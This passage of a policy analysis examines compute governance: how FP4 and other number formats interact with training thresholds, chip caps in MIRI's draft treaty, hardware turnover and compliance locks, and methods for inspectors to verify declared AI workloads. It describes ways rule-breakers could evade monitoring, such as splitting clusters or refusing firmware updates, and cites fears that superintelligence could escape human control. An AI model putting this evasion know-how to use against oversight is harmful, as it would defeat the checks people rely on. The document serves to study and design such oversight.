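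The threshold allows substantial training. At half their peak FP8 rate, 757 H200s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months. The bureau accepted comments on the rule for 60 days, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how it combines data centres.

### Which operations count towards a training threshold

The EU AI Act sets a threshold for models rather than chips. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and makes no adjustment for bit width, so a multiplication in FP4 counts the same as one in FP32.

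It is less clear whether integer operations count. Read literally, a rule that counts floating-point operations excludes them. But when an A100 runs an FP4 model on its integer circuits, the integers represent floating-point numbers, so the same calculation could count on one chip and arguably not on another. This matters little so far, because most models with INT4 weights still multiply them in BF16.

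State laws in California and New York count each operation equally, regardless of how short its numbers are. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and also counts integer operations.

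The wording resembles that of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. It did not specify a number format, which makes a large difference when the threshold is a rate. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s in FP16, 50,500 H100s in FP8, or 6,700 B300s in FP4.

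For a training total, the format matters mainly when someone estimates the number of operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two methods:

- From the hardware: number of chips × training time × peak rate × share of the peak used
- From the model: about 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The second method gives the same answer in every format. It puts Nemotron 3 Ultra at 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold. The first method works only if the peak rate and the share of it used refer to the same format. A B300 training in BF16 at 40% of its peak does 1,000 trillion operations a second. Applying that 40% to the FP4 peak would give 6,000 trillion, which is six times too high, and the guidelines allow an error of only 30%. The second method is safer for a run like Ultra's, which mixes NVFP4, MXFP8 and BF16 and so has no single peak rate.

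Because operations count equally in every format, a developer close to a threshold has a reason to avoid FP4. Cim and colleagues needed 8–9% more tokens in MXFP4, and therefore 8–9% more operations, so FP4 saves time and money but uses slightly more of a FLOP allowance.

As operations get cheaper, more developers can afford to reach a fixed threshold. At the rents in IFP's 2025 report and 50% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations in FP8 cost about $79 million on H200s and $57 million on B300s. A 28% gain from FP4 lowers the B300 cost to about $45 million. If FP4 training reached half of its peak rate, the cost would be $19 million. California limits the effect on smaller companies by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

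### The draft agreement's count and its cluster cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, has proposed much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that exist when it takes effect. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

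The draft would count operations both as FP16-equivalents and in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher result. It does not give a conversion rate. If an operation's weight is proportional to its bit length, as in TPP, a run of 10²⁴ FP32 operations would count as 2 × 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁴ FP4 operations would convert to only 0.25 × 10²⁴, so the unconverted count of 10²⁴ would apply. New narrow formats therefore cannot weaken the limit on training itself.

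The limit on hardware is easier to weaken. The draft would let owners keep chips outside monitored sites only in clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 "or" a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The two measures give the same count for an H100 but not for later chips. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by FP16 rate and 3.8 by TPP, while a Rubin chip counts as 4.0 by FP16 rate and 8.8 by TPP.

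The cap is meant to make secret training too slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in FP8 at half their peak rate, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 731 days

B300s running in FP4 would be faster on either reading:

- By TPP, the cap is 253,184, which allows 4 chips. At half their peak FP4 rate, they would take about 390 days.
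- By FP16 rate, the cap is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, which allows 6 chips. They would take about 260 days.

However, the draft also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. Four B300s have 1,152 GB and five have 1,440 GB, so the memory cap allows only four on either reading. The next table applies all three limits to each chip. Its times assume each chip runs its fastest native format at half the peak rate for that format.

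| Chip | Allowed by TPP | Allowed by FP16 rate | Allowed by memory | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 126 | 126 | 40 | 12.7 years |
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 50 | 16 | 12.7 years |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 years |
| H200 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 3.6 years |
| B200 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 386 days |
| B300 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 386 days |
| Rubin | 1 | 3 | 4 | 661 days by TPP, 220 by FP16 rate |

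(The table ignores a difference of 0.05% between the H100's TPP in FP16 and in FP8, which would otherwise put 16 H100s just over their own limit.)

The memory cap is strictest for old chips, which have a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic. It would cut the largest legal group of A100s from 50 to 16. It doesn't capture Rubin's faster arithmetic, because Rubin has the same memory as the B300 but more than twice the FP4 rate. If arithmetic keeps growing faster than memory, the choice between TPP and FP16 rate will matter more with each generation. The drafters could settle that choice by using whichever reading gives the higher number, as they already do for FLOP.

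Assuming half of the FP4 peak is optimistic for now. With a 28% gain over FP8, four B300s would need about 900 days, longer than the 16 H100s would. Better software might achieve the shorter times.

A full secret training run would still be slow, but further training of an existing model is quicker. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days, and four B300s could reach it in as little as 39. An offender could also split the work among several small sites. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to find the chips.

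Progress in algorithms would weaken the cap faster than changes in number format do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would match the 1.9-fold drop from 731 days to 386 in about seven months. For this reason, the draft would restrict research into better algorithms.

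### Ways to keep limits up to date

One remedy is to use several metrics at once, but this works only if exceeding any one of them is enough for a chip to be restricted. The original American rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and fast links of at least 600 GB/s. NVIDIA cut the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s without changing its arithmetic performance and sold it in China as the A800. The 2023 rule dropped the link test. The January 2026 rule and MIRI's draft both avoid the problem by requiring a chip or cluster to stay below every limit to qualify for lighter treatment.

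A rule that uses more metrics has more ways to restrict harmless hardware. The memory cap in MIRI's draft would force the owner of 50 A100s to put most of them in a monitored site, although together they are slower than 16 H100s. This drawback may be acceptable, because memory is harder to speed up with a new format than arithmetic is. Memory bandwidth would be a useful third limit for inference. American exporters already have to report it for the H200, along with link bandwidth, memory capacity and power use, so officials have the data to set further limits.

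Governments can also change the unit they use to measure computing power. Until 2006, American controls on computers used Composite Theoretical Performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the departments in charge concluded that this measure had not kept up with computer architecture. It rated systems made from cheap, widely available processors about as highly as specialised supercomputers of much greater military importance. Its replacement counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited the simulations that worried officials at the time. But it ranks chips in almost the reverse order of their usefulness for AI. The H200's 64-bit rate is 48 times that of the newer B300, so the H200 would appear far more powerful.

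The people in charge now accept that revision is necessary. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology." The arrangements for doing so vary:

| Rule | Who can revise the limit | How |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security | New rule, which can take effect on publication |
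| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, if the Parliament and Council do not object |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | New law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| MIRI's draft | Head of the treaty's technical body | At once for 30 days, then with the Executive Council's approval |

The ability to change US chip export rules quickly also has drawbacks. American companies have had to follow three major policy changes in under two years, and a government that favors looser controls can quickly raise a limit that a stricter one set. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness, because the United States and China could each veto an extension after 30 days, and a country that had just bought many of the new chips would have a motive to do so.

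Lowering a cap also makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to fall to 8. They expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily but to struggle with clusters of fewer than 100. A lower cap would also affect more hobbyists and small companies. Under a cap of 8 H100-equivalents measured by TPP, an owner could keep two B300s but not a standard server of any Blackwell chip.

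Thresholds based on capability would avoid the problem of number formats, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether trained in 4 bits or 16. Scher and colleagues would prefer such thresholds but argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, the model exists and someone could steal or copy it.

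The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. Its legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have them. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using evidence such as benchmark results and number of users. This makes an outdated threshold less harmful, but it creates more work for regulators and less certainty for developers.

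MIRI's draft also checks a model's capabilities during training. Inspectors could examine copies of the model in any run above 10²² FLOP and pause the run if they found worrying behaviour. These runs would also be restricted to approved techniques, so inspectors could block a new 4-bit training method until they understood its effects. Neither power would apply to small, unmonitored clusters, where the hardware cap is the only limit.

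Tests of a model's capabilities cannot replace hardware limits on exports, because a chip can run any model that fits in its memory. Officials could instead measure how fast a chip trains a standard model, so that FP4 would count for the speed it delivers in practice. The laboratories that test H200 shipments could probably run such a benchmark. But the results would depend on software, which can more than double a chip's speed after it is sold, so officials would have to allow for future software improvements.

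## Whether hardware turnover solves the problem of chips already sold

A hardware limit works only on chips that inspectors can find or that enforce the limit themselves. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Chipmakers did not design these chips to show outsiders how owners use them.

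Waiting for hardware turnover would only partly solve the problem of chips already sold. If every new chip has monitoring features, and new chips keep getting faster and more numerous, the old ones will soon provide only a tiny share of the world's computing power. However, better training methods keep increasing what the old chips can do.

### The argument from turnover

Shavit (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, which inspectors would check for illegal training runs. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips. Many lacked the necessary security hardware, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Shavit suggested that the importance of these older chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long trend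 towards fitting more transistors on a chip. Shavit didn't treat this as a full solution, because inspectors could not rely on detecting training runs small enough to do on the old chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the argument more confidently. They want chips to check their own location, stop working without regular authorisation and connect only to approved chips. As owners replace their hardware, "new generations can incorporate more advanced security features by default", so the proportion of secure chips rises and unauthorised use becomes harder and more expensive. Their main concern here is smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states, and they don't expect perfect security. They also want officials to verify that obsolete chips are disposed of, so that nobody quietly resells them.

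The most ambitious feature is a compliance lock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a chip that won't run work that breaks the rules. For example, the chip could slow down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation of compliance from the inspecting side. If the chips are also tamper-proof, a hidden data centre full of them soon becomes useless, even if inspectors never find it.

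*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build a related lock. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control an essential step. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence and falls with every operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

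Only a few countries would have to agree to put locks on new chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips is in a small group of allied countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement through which such countries could require security features on all new state-of-the-art chips.

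Compliance locks do nothing about chips made without them. Baker and colleagues say that the locks would help only after authorities had tracked down the chip factories "and perhaps older AI compute clusters". Whether authorities would need to find the older clusters depends on what those clusters could still do.

### Share or absolute number

Scher and colleagues reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total. About 390 H100s, running in FP8 at half their peak rate, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, which is the limit in the group's draft treaty. Those chips are 0.0026% of 15 million H100s, and they could still reach the limit if the world's computing power grew a hundredfold.

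In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) agrees that enough untracked chips could undermine restraint even if governments track most chips. But Barnett expects new production to be considerably easier to track than old chips, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. So the turnover argument may well be right about new chips.

Smugglers can shop for unlocked chips, so the share of chips that are locked matters less than it would if rule-breakers got their chips at random. If the locks worked well, unlocked chips would probably sell for more, giving their owners a reason to keep them working. Turnover could also make old chips harder to track. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but when their operators upgrade, the old chips may go to smaller buyers.

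*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the best case for looking at shares of total computing power. Better algorithms make a small cluster more capable, but they usually help large clusters too. Whoever has the most computing power should therefore stay ahead, and could use that lead to build defences before others catch up. On this view, governments only need to control the moving frontier. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely.

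Scher and colleagues disagree because they expect some AI-enabled weapons to be too hard to defend against and fear that a superintelligent system could escape human control. If a certain level of capability is catastrophic for everyone, having someone else further ahead doesn't help. The dispute over old chips is largely about whether defence can keep up.

Timing is a problem on either view. Petrie warns that a new chip design needs years to reach production, and that replacing the accelerators already in use takes even longer. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the security features robust. Citing the same CNAS researchers, Ansari (2026) adds four years for wide enough deployment in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*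 (2025) gives a somewhat more optimistic estimate of one to five years for tamper-proof chips.

### A small model of the old stock

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a working lock. Call the chips sold before that date the old stock. If the world's total computing power doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years:

- the old stock's share of the total = 2^(−*t*/*T*)
- the fraction of the old stock that still works = 0.91^*t*
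- what the old stock can do, compared with the start = (0.91 × *g*)^*t*

The 0.91 comes from assuming that 9% of chips fail each year, which is probably too high. *g* is the yearly improvement in training efficiency. If *g* is 3, reaching a given level of capability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. The third formula assumes that whoever holds the old chips can use the improved methods.

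Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, the rate was roughly six times a year. These figures cover new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time for global capacity at seven months. Petrie cites an older Epoch AI estimate of ten months for NVIDIA's chips. The table adds a hypothetical 18 months, which might apply if electricity ran short or an agreement limited chip production.

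| Doubling time of total computing power | Old share after 2 years | Old share after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9% | 0.9% |
| 9 months | 16% | 2.5% |
| 10 months | 19% | 3.6% |
| 18 months | 40% | 16% |

Turnover works well by this measure. At the current rate, locked chips would provide 90% of the world's computing power within two and a half years and 99% within five. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow this shift, so a government cannot rely on both a production limit and rapid turnover.

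Older chips' share of the world's computing capacity also depends on how capacity is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. If both rates lasted four years, the chips in use at the start would provide 0.2% of the capacity for agents but 2.2% of the 8-bit computing power. Older chips fall behind faster at running agents, which depends more on memory and fast links.

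In absolute terms, the old stock shrinks slowly. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 69% of the chips still work after four years. Upgrading a data centre doesn't reduce the stock unless someone destroys the old chips.

Estimates of *g* vary much more than estimates of *T*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Because it measures the price of running models, this figure is only indirect evidence about training. Scher and colleagues also use a threefold rate, from a separate estimate for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, though relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates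 by almost a factor of ten. The highest of these estimates, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is a weighted average of about 60-fold a year. It is based on tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least training.

The next table shows what the surviving old chips could do, where 1 is what the whole old stock could do at the start.

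| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 3× | 2.7 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10× | 9.1 | 83 | 6,900 |
| 60× | 55 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |

The last figure is not a serious forecast, because nobody knows whether such a rate could continue for four years. But at a 60-fold improvement a year, the old chips would gain about as much in one year as they would in four years at the threefold rate. The failure rate has little effect by comparison. With a threefold improvement each year and no failures, the figure of 56 would rise to 81. Any efficiency gain above about 10% a year outweighs the failures.

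A hidden project might gain less than these rates suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that most measured progress in pretraining comes from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. In its hypothetical example, a new algorithm improves efficiency 2-fold in a tiny run and 1,000-fold in a very large one. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress may come from better data, which a hidden project would have to obtain. But even a 1.5-fold improvement each year would let the surviving chips do 3.5 times as much after four years.

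The same model can be used to test Aarne and Petrie's argument about staying ahead. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the world's ability to train AI models grows 7.5 times a year and reaches 56 times its starting level after about two years. The surviving old chips together would reach that level at the end of year four, so turnover would have put them two years behind. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, they would be only about 15 months behind, because faster progress in algorithms makes the number of chips less important.

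Two years could be enough time to fix software vulnerabilities that a new model can exploit, but it seems short for preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for an engineered pandemic. The two-year gap is for the whole stock of old chips. A secret project would control only part of that stock, so it would be further behind.

A fixed limit like MIRI's allows more capability every year as algorithms improve. To hold capability at its starting level, a cap of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster would have to fall below one H100 after about two and a half years of threefold annual progress. In the model, stopping algorithmic progress, as MIRI tries to do in its draft, limits the capability of old chips far more than turnover does, reducing the four-year figure from 56 to 0.69.

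Delay makes the problem worse under every assumption. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the pool of chips without such mechanisms will keep growing until they are ready. With a nine-month doubling time, a nine-month delay doubles the old stock, and chip failures would then take more than seven years to halve it. At that rate of growth, a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would become 60 million after 18 months and about 600 million after four years.

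The model also assumes that the first locks work. Baker and colleagues consider the security features in current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers can fix some firmware after a sale, but they usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits. If someone broke the lock on a whole generation of chips, those chips would join the unmonitored stock and could easily outnumber the chips already there.

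### Devaluing old chips on purpose

If turnover is too slow, governments or chipmakers could try to make old chips less useful. In principle, they could do this through number formats or three other changes that already happen for commercial reasons, or they could buy the chips back. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use number formats this way.

| Measure | Who would have to agree | Who would bear the cost |
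|---|---|---|
| New native formats | Chipmakers | Buyers of new chips, and programmers who adapt software |
| Releasing models only in new formats | Every developer of strong open models, including those in China | Universities and small companies with old chips |
| Models that need large scale-up domains | Model developers | Cloud companies with older servers, and their customers |
| Ending software support | Each chipmaker, for its own chips | Owners who depend on updates |
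| Buy-back or exchange | Governments and owners, plus chipmakers for an exchange | Taxpayers, or owners if the price is low and the sale compulsory |

A new native format makes new chips faster without slowing old ones. Old chips can emulate the format with a bounded slowdown, and a secret project could instead keep training in FP8. A compact format can even help old hardware by saving memory, as MXFP4 did. Chipmakers could design a format with numbers too long for old chips to multiply in one step, but the new chips would then need larger multipliers, and their buyers would pay for precision that AI doesn't need.

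Developers could also release models only in the new format, but one person with the weights can convert them for everyone else, as Red Hat AI quickly did with Kimi K3. A new format might therefore delay owners of old chips by a few days, and it wouldn't affect anyone who trains a model from scratch. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them would be a stronger barrier. But the weights would no longer be open in the usual sense, and one leaked decrypted copy would defeat the encryption.

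Larger scale-up domains have done more to reduce the commercial value of old chips, especially for serving large models at high speed. If developers designed all their models for 72-chip domains, Hopper servers would lose many of their customers. But someone with a hidden cluster may not mind slow answers and could choose a model that suits the hardware. Large domains also matter much less for training, except perhaps in the largest clusters.

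Ending software support requires the fewest decisions because NVIDIA can do it alone, as it did for the V100. But existing programs keep working after support ends, and someone with an isolated cluster can manage without security updates.

A chipmaker could use software support as leverage over the owners of chips it has already sold. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. Scher and colleagues object that owners could refuse to install new firmware. NVIDIA could respond by making future software run only on chips with the update, so owners would have to accept the licence to get new features. This could work on cloud companies, which need current software. But their data centres are also the easiest for inspectors to find, and a secret project could keep using the old software. Foreign governments might also see the licence as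 a remote off-switch under American control and buy more chips from other countries.

These four measures mostly hurt owners who sell computing power openly, but they barely reduce a determined rule-breaker's ability to train a model.

### Buying back, exchanging and retrofitting

Destroying old chips reduces their absolute number. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. An owner might want more than that. At September 2026 rents, an H100 that is always rented out earns about $25,500 a year after electricity and upkeep, so $30,000 would cover only 14 months of income. A buy-back would cost less if the government waited and rents fell, but the chips would become more capable in the meantime.

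In an exchange, owners would trade old chips for new, locked ones. About 1.6 million chips as fast as the B200 could match the FP8 performance of 4 million H100s. At the earlier estimate of $59,000 each, they would cost about $94 billion, and they would use less electricity than the chips they replaced. But 1.6 million is about half the number of Blackwell chips companies had installed by the end of 2025, so during a shortage other customers would have to wait. The exchange also couldn't start until chipmakers had a lock good enough to install.

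A voluntary scheme would miss the owners who matter most, because someone planning a secret training run has little reason to accept a buy-back. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to submit their chips for monitoring, and expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. Governments would need to know who owns the chips before they could tell who had failed to hand them in.

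Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin with a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registries. They think it could fairly easily cover a very high share of chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them. Owners would then register their chips and accept some oversight, and authorities would recall a fraction of the chips to add security features. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system that could record the disposal of chips. Countries would report the location and identity of each advanced chip, and could keep data-centre chips only at approved types of site, including special facilities for eliminating them.

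Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent for one country helping to secure another's dangerous materials. The United States started the programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, to help contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. A wealthy government could similarly pay for other countries to hand in old AI chips. The comparison is weaker for chips that earn money, because their owners would lose income as well as getting rid of a security risk.

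Retrofitting existing chips with monitoring equipment would let owners keep them. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Inspectors could attach some versions to existing hardware and compare the readings with what the owner claims to be running. Precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but could miss more undeclared work. These methods still need research, and they would work only at sites that inspectors know about.

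Any of these schemes would miss some chips. If a census found 99.9% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, it would miss 15,000, or 38 times the 390 that could break MIRI's training limit in a month. A violator would still have to gather enough of the missing chips without anyone noticing. Aarne and Petrie consider such a gap tolerable if people could do about as much with consumer graphics cards, which the two would probably exempt from the rules.

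Scher and colleagues also discuss decommissioning the existing chips along with the supply chain that makes them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose instead to keep the chips and monitor them, so that people could keep using today's AI models.

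## Agreements that need hardware to stay the same

MIRI's draft treaty would let existing chips keep running under supervision, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from secret training. Scher and colleagues list several methods. Operators could declare what their chips are running, and inspectors could rerun some of it. Sensors could measure power and network traffic, and features built into the chips could report or restrict their use. All of these depend on hardware details, so tools that work on one generation may fail on the next.

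### Why a rerun gives a different answer

Suppose an operator declares that a chip spent an hour answering questions with a particular model. An inspector could pick some answers at random, give the same model the same inputs and compare the results. Any mismatch would prove the declaration false if the arithmetic were exact, but floating-point addition rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In FP16, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0.

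Different generations of chips add numbers in different orders. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the order in *Hawkeye* by feeding carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. When an A100 adds 16 products to a running total, it adds the first eight and then the other eight. An H100 adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit. In one short FP16 calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an A100 gives 0.0020 and an L40S, from NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace generation, gives 0.

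These differences can build up during training, and narrow formats seem to make them worse. The MX specification defines how a chip stores the numbers but leaves the order of addition and the rounding to the chipmaker. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-weight model in MXFP4 on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with identical data and starting weights. The losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text, with a maximum of 13%, and 1.19% on code, with a maximum of 20%. Splitting the model across four chips instead of two changed 18 times as many output tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16.

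In NVIDIA's test of a 12-billion-weight model, training in NVFP4 instead of FP8 changed the loss by about 1%. An inspector who tolerates the typical gap between AMD and NVIDIA chips therefore could not tell from the loss which format an operator had used.

### Checking within a tolerance

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance by measuring how much honest setups differ. The operator and the inspector use the same random seed to choose each token, so more than 98% of tokens match. When two tokens differ, the inspector measures how close the operator's token came to being chosen by the inspector's own calculation, and averages this score over many tokens.

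With Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected four deliberate changes within a few thousand tokens, even when the honest group included both A100s and H200s. It detected the largest change, replacing 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones, within 300 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the differences between honest runs on A100s and H200s were large enough to hide a small increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The method could detect the increase again when the inspector used the same type of chip as the operator.

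Comparing values from inside the model needs fewer tokens, but it still takes more data per token when the chips don't match. When the operator and inspector both used H200s, less than one byte of extra data per token was enough to reveal that the Qwen model had an 8-bit cache. When the operator used an A100 and the inspector used an H200, it took 7.25 bytes.

*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, concludes that such systems need "single-architecture policies", meaning everyone uses the same generation of chip. Inspectors who follow this advice would have to keep working chips from every generation still in use, so even an obsolete chip would have some value as a reference.

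Any tolerance also gives a dishonest operator some room, because small deliberate changes can pass for rounding.

### Checking to the last bit

An inspector can avoid the tolerance by emulating the original chip in software. Badash and colleagues built CPU programs that reproduce Tensor Core multiplication for Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace chips, and all 100,000 random test multiplications matched exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) extended the idea to a whole language model with 4 billion weights. The emulator exactly matched the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, on four types of NVIDIA chip. It also matched all 71 million values checked in attention.

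The operator can run its usual software at full speed but has to record the chip model, the weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. The inspector then reruns a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. For a model with 100 billion active weights, Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could do the arithmetic for that many checks in a day, and that the extra computation for emulation would raise the number to at least 30.

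But each generation needs its own emulator profile, and software updates can also change results. Cankaya found that updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted some of a model's internal values by 1–5% on the same type of chip. Some programs that convert INT4 weights, including the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even the same chip gives different answers on repeated runs. Training programs often do this too, and Cankaya's emulator covers only inference.

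Another approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library to do this, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained with it. Anyone can replay any step of that training on an ordinary CPU, an Apple chip or a consumer NVIDIA card and get identical results. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of BF16 training. They also point out that a fixed order does not guarantee identical results in low-precision formats, because vendors round intermediate results differently.

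CertiSum, the paper's own method, uses the fact that a sum with no rounding comes out the same in any order. Every FP4 value is a multiple of 0.5, so every product of two values is a multiple of 0.25 and is at most 144 of those units in size. An FP32 running total can hold any whole number of units up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, the 12,288 products in the earlier GPT-3 example add up to at most 1.8 million units, so nothing is rounded. Blocks with different scales use up the available range faster, but on web text 99.2% of the sums still fitted within FP32's precision. CertiSum checks for this while the model trains, and calculates a sum exactly by other means when it cannot confirm that the fast result is exact.

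With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA chips produced bit-identical results for all 200 steps. Training steps with larger inputs took 12–61% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 but were still about as fast as in BF16 or faster. So MXFP4 may be easier to make fully reproducible than BF16, even though it is less reproducible by default. An H100 could presumably get the same results by emulation, since the correct answer no longer depends on the chip, but Rhyner and colleagues tested only chips with native MXFP4. A switch to NVFP4 would require new checks and kernels.

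An agreement that required software to produce exactly the same results on different chips would have much less need for identical hardware. Operators' workloads would run more slowly, and the evidence so far comes from short runs on up to four GPUs.

### Sensors need recalibrating

Inspectors can only rerun work that an operator has declared. To find undeclared work, they could measure the chips from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of an H200 ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The power draw during weight updates made training especially easy to recognise.

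This is much better than an ordinary electricity meter can do. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Even 97% accuracy would mean about 300 wrong labels in one check of 10,000 chips, so inspectors would need repeated measurements or other evidence. Researchers also haven't systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work.

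The patterns may be specific to the chip. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also come from an H200, the NVL version. A newer chip finishes each training step sooner, manages its power differently and may use another number format. Inspectors would probably need new recordings for each chip generation, of both the work they want to detect and the work they want to permit.

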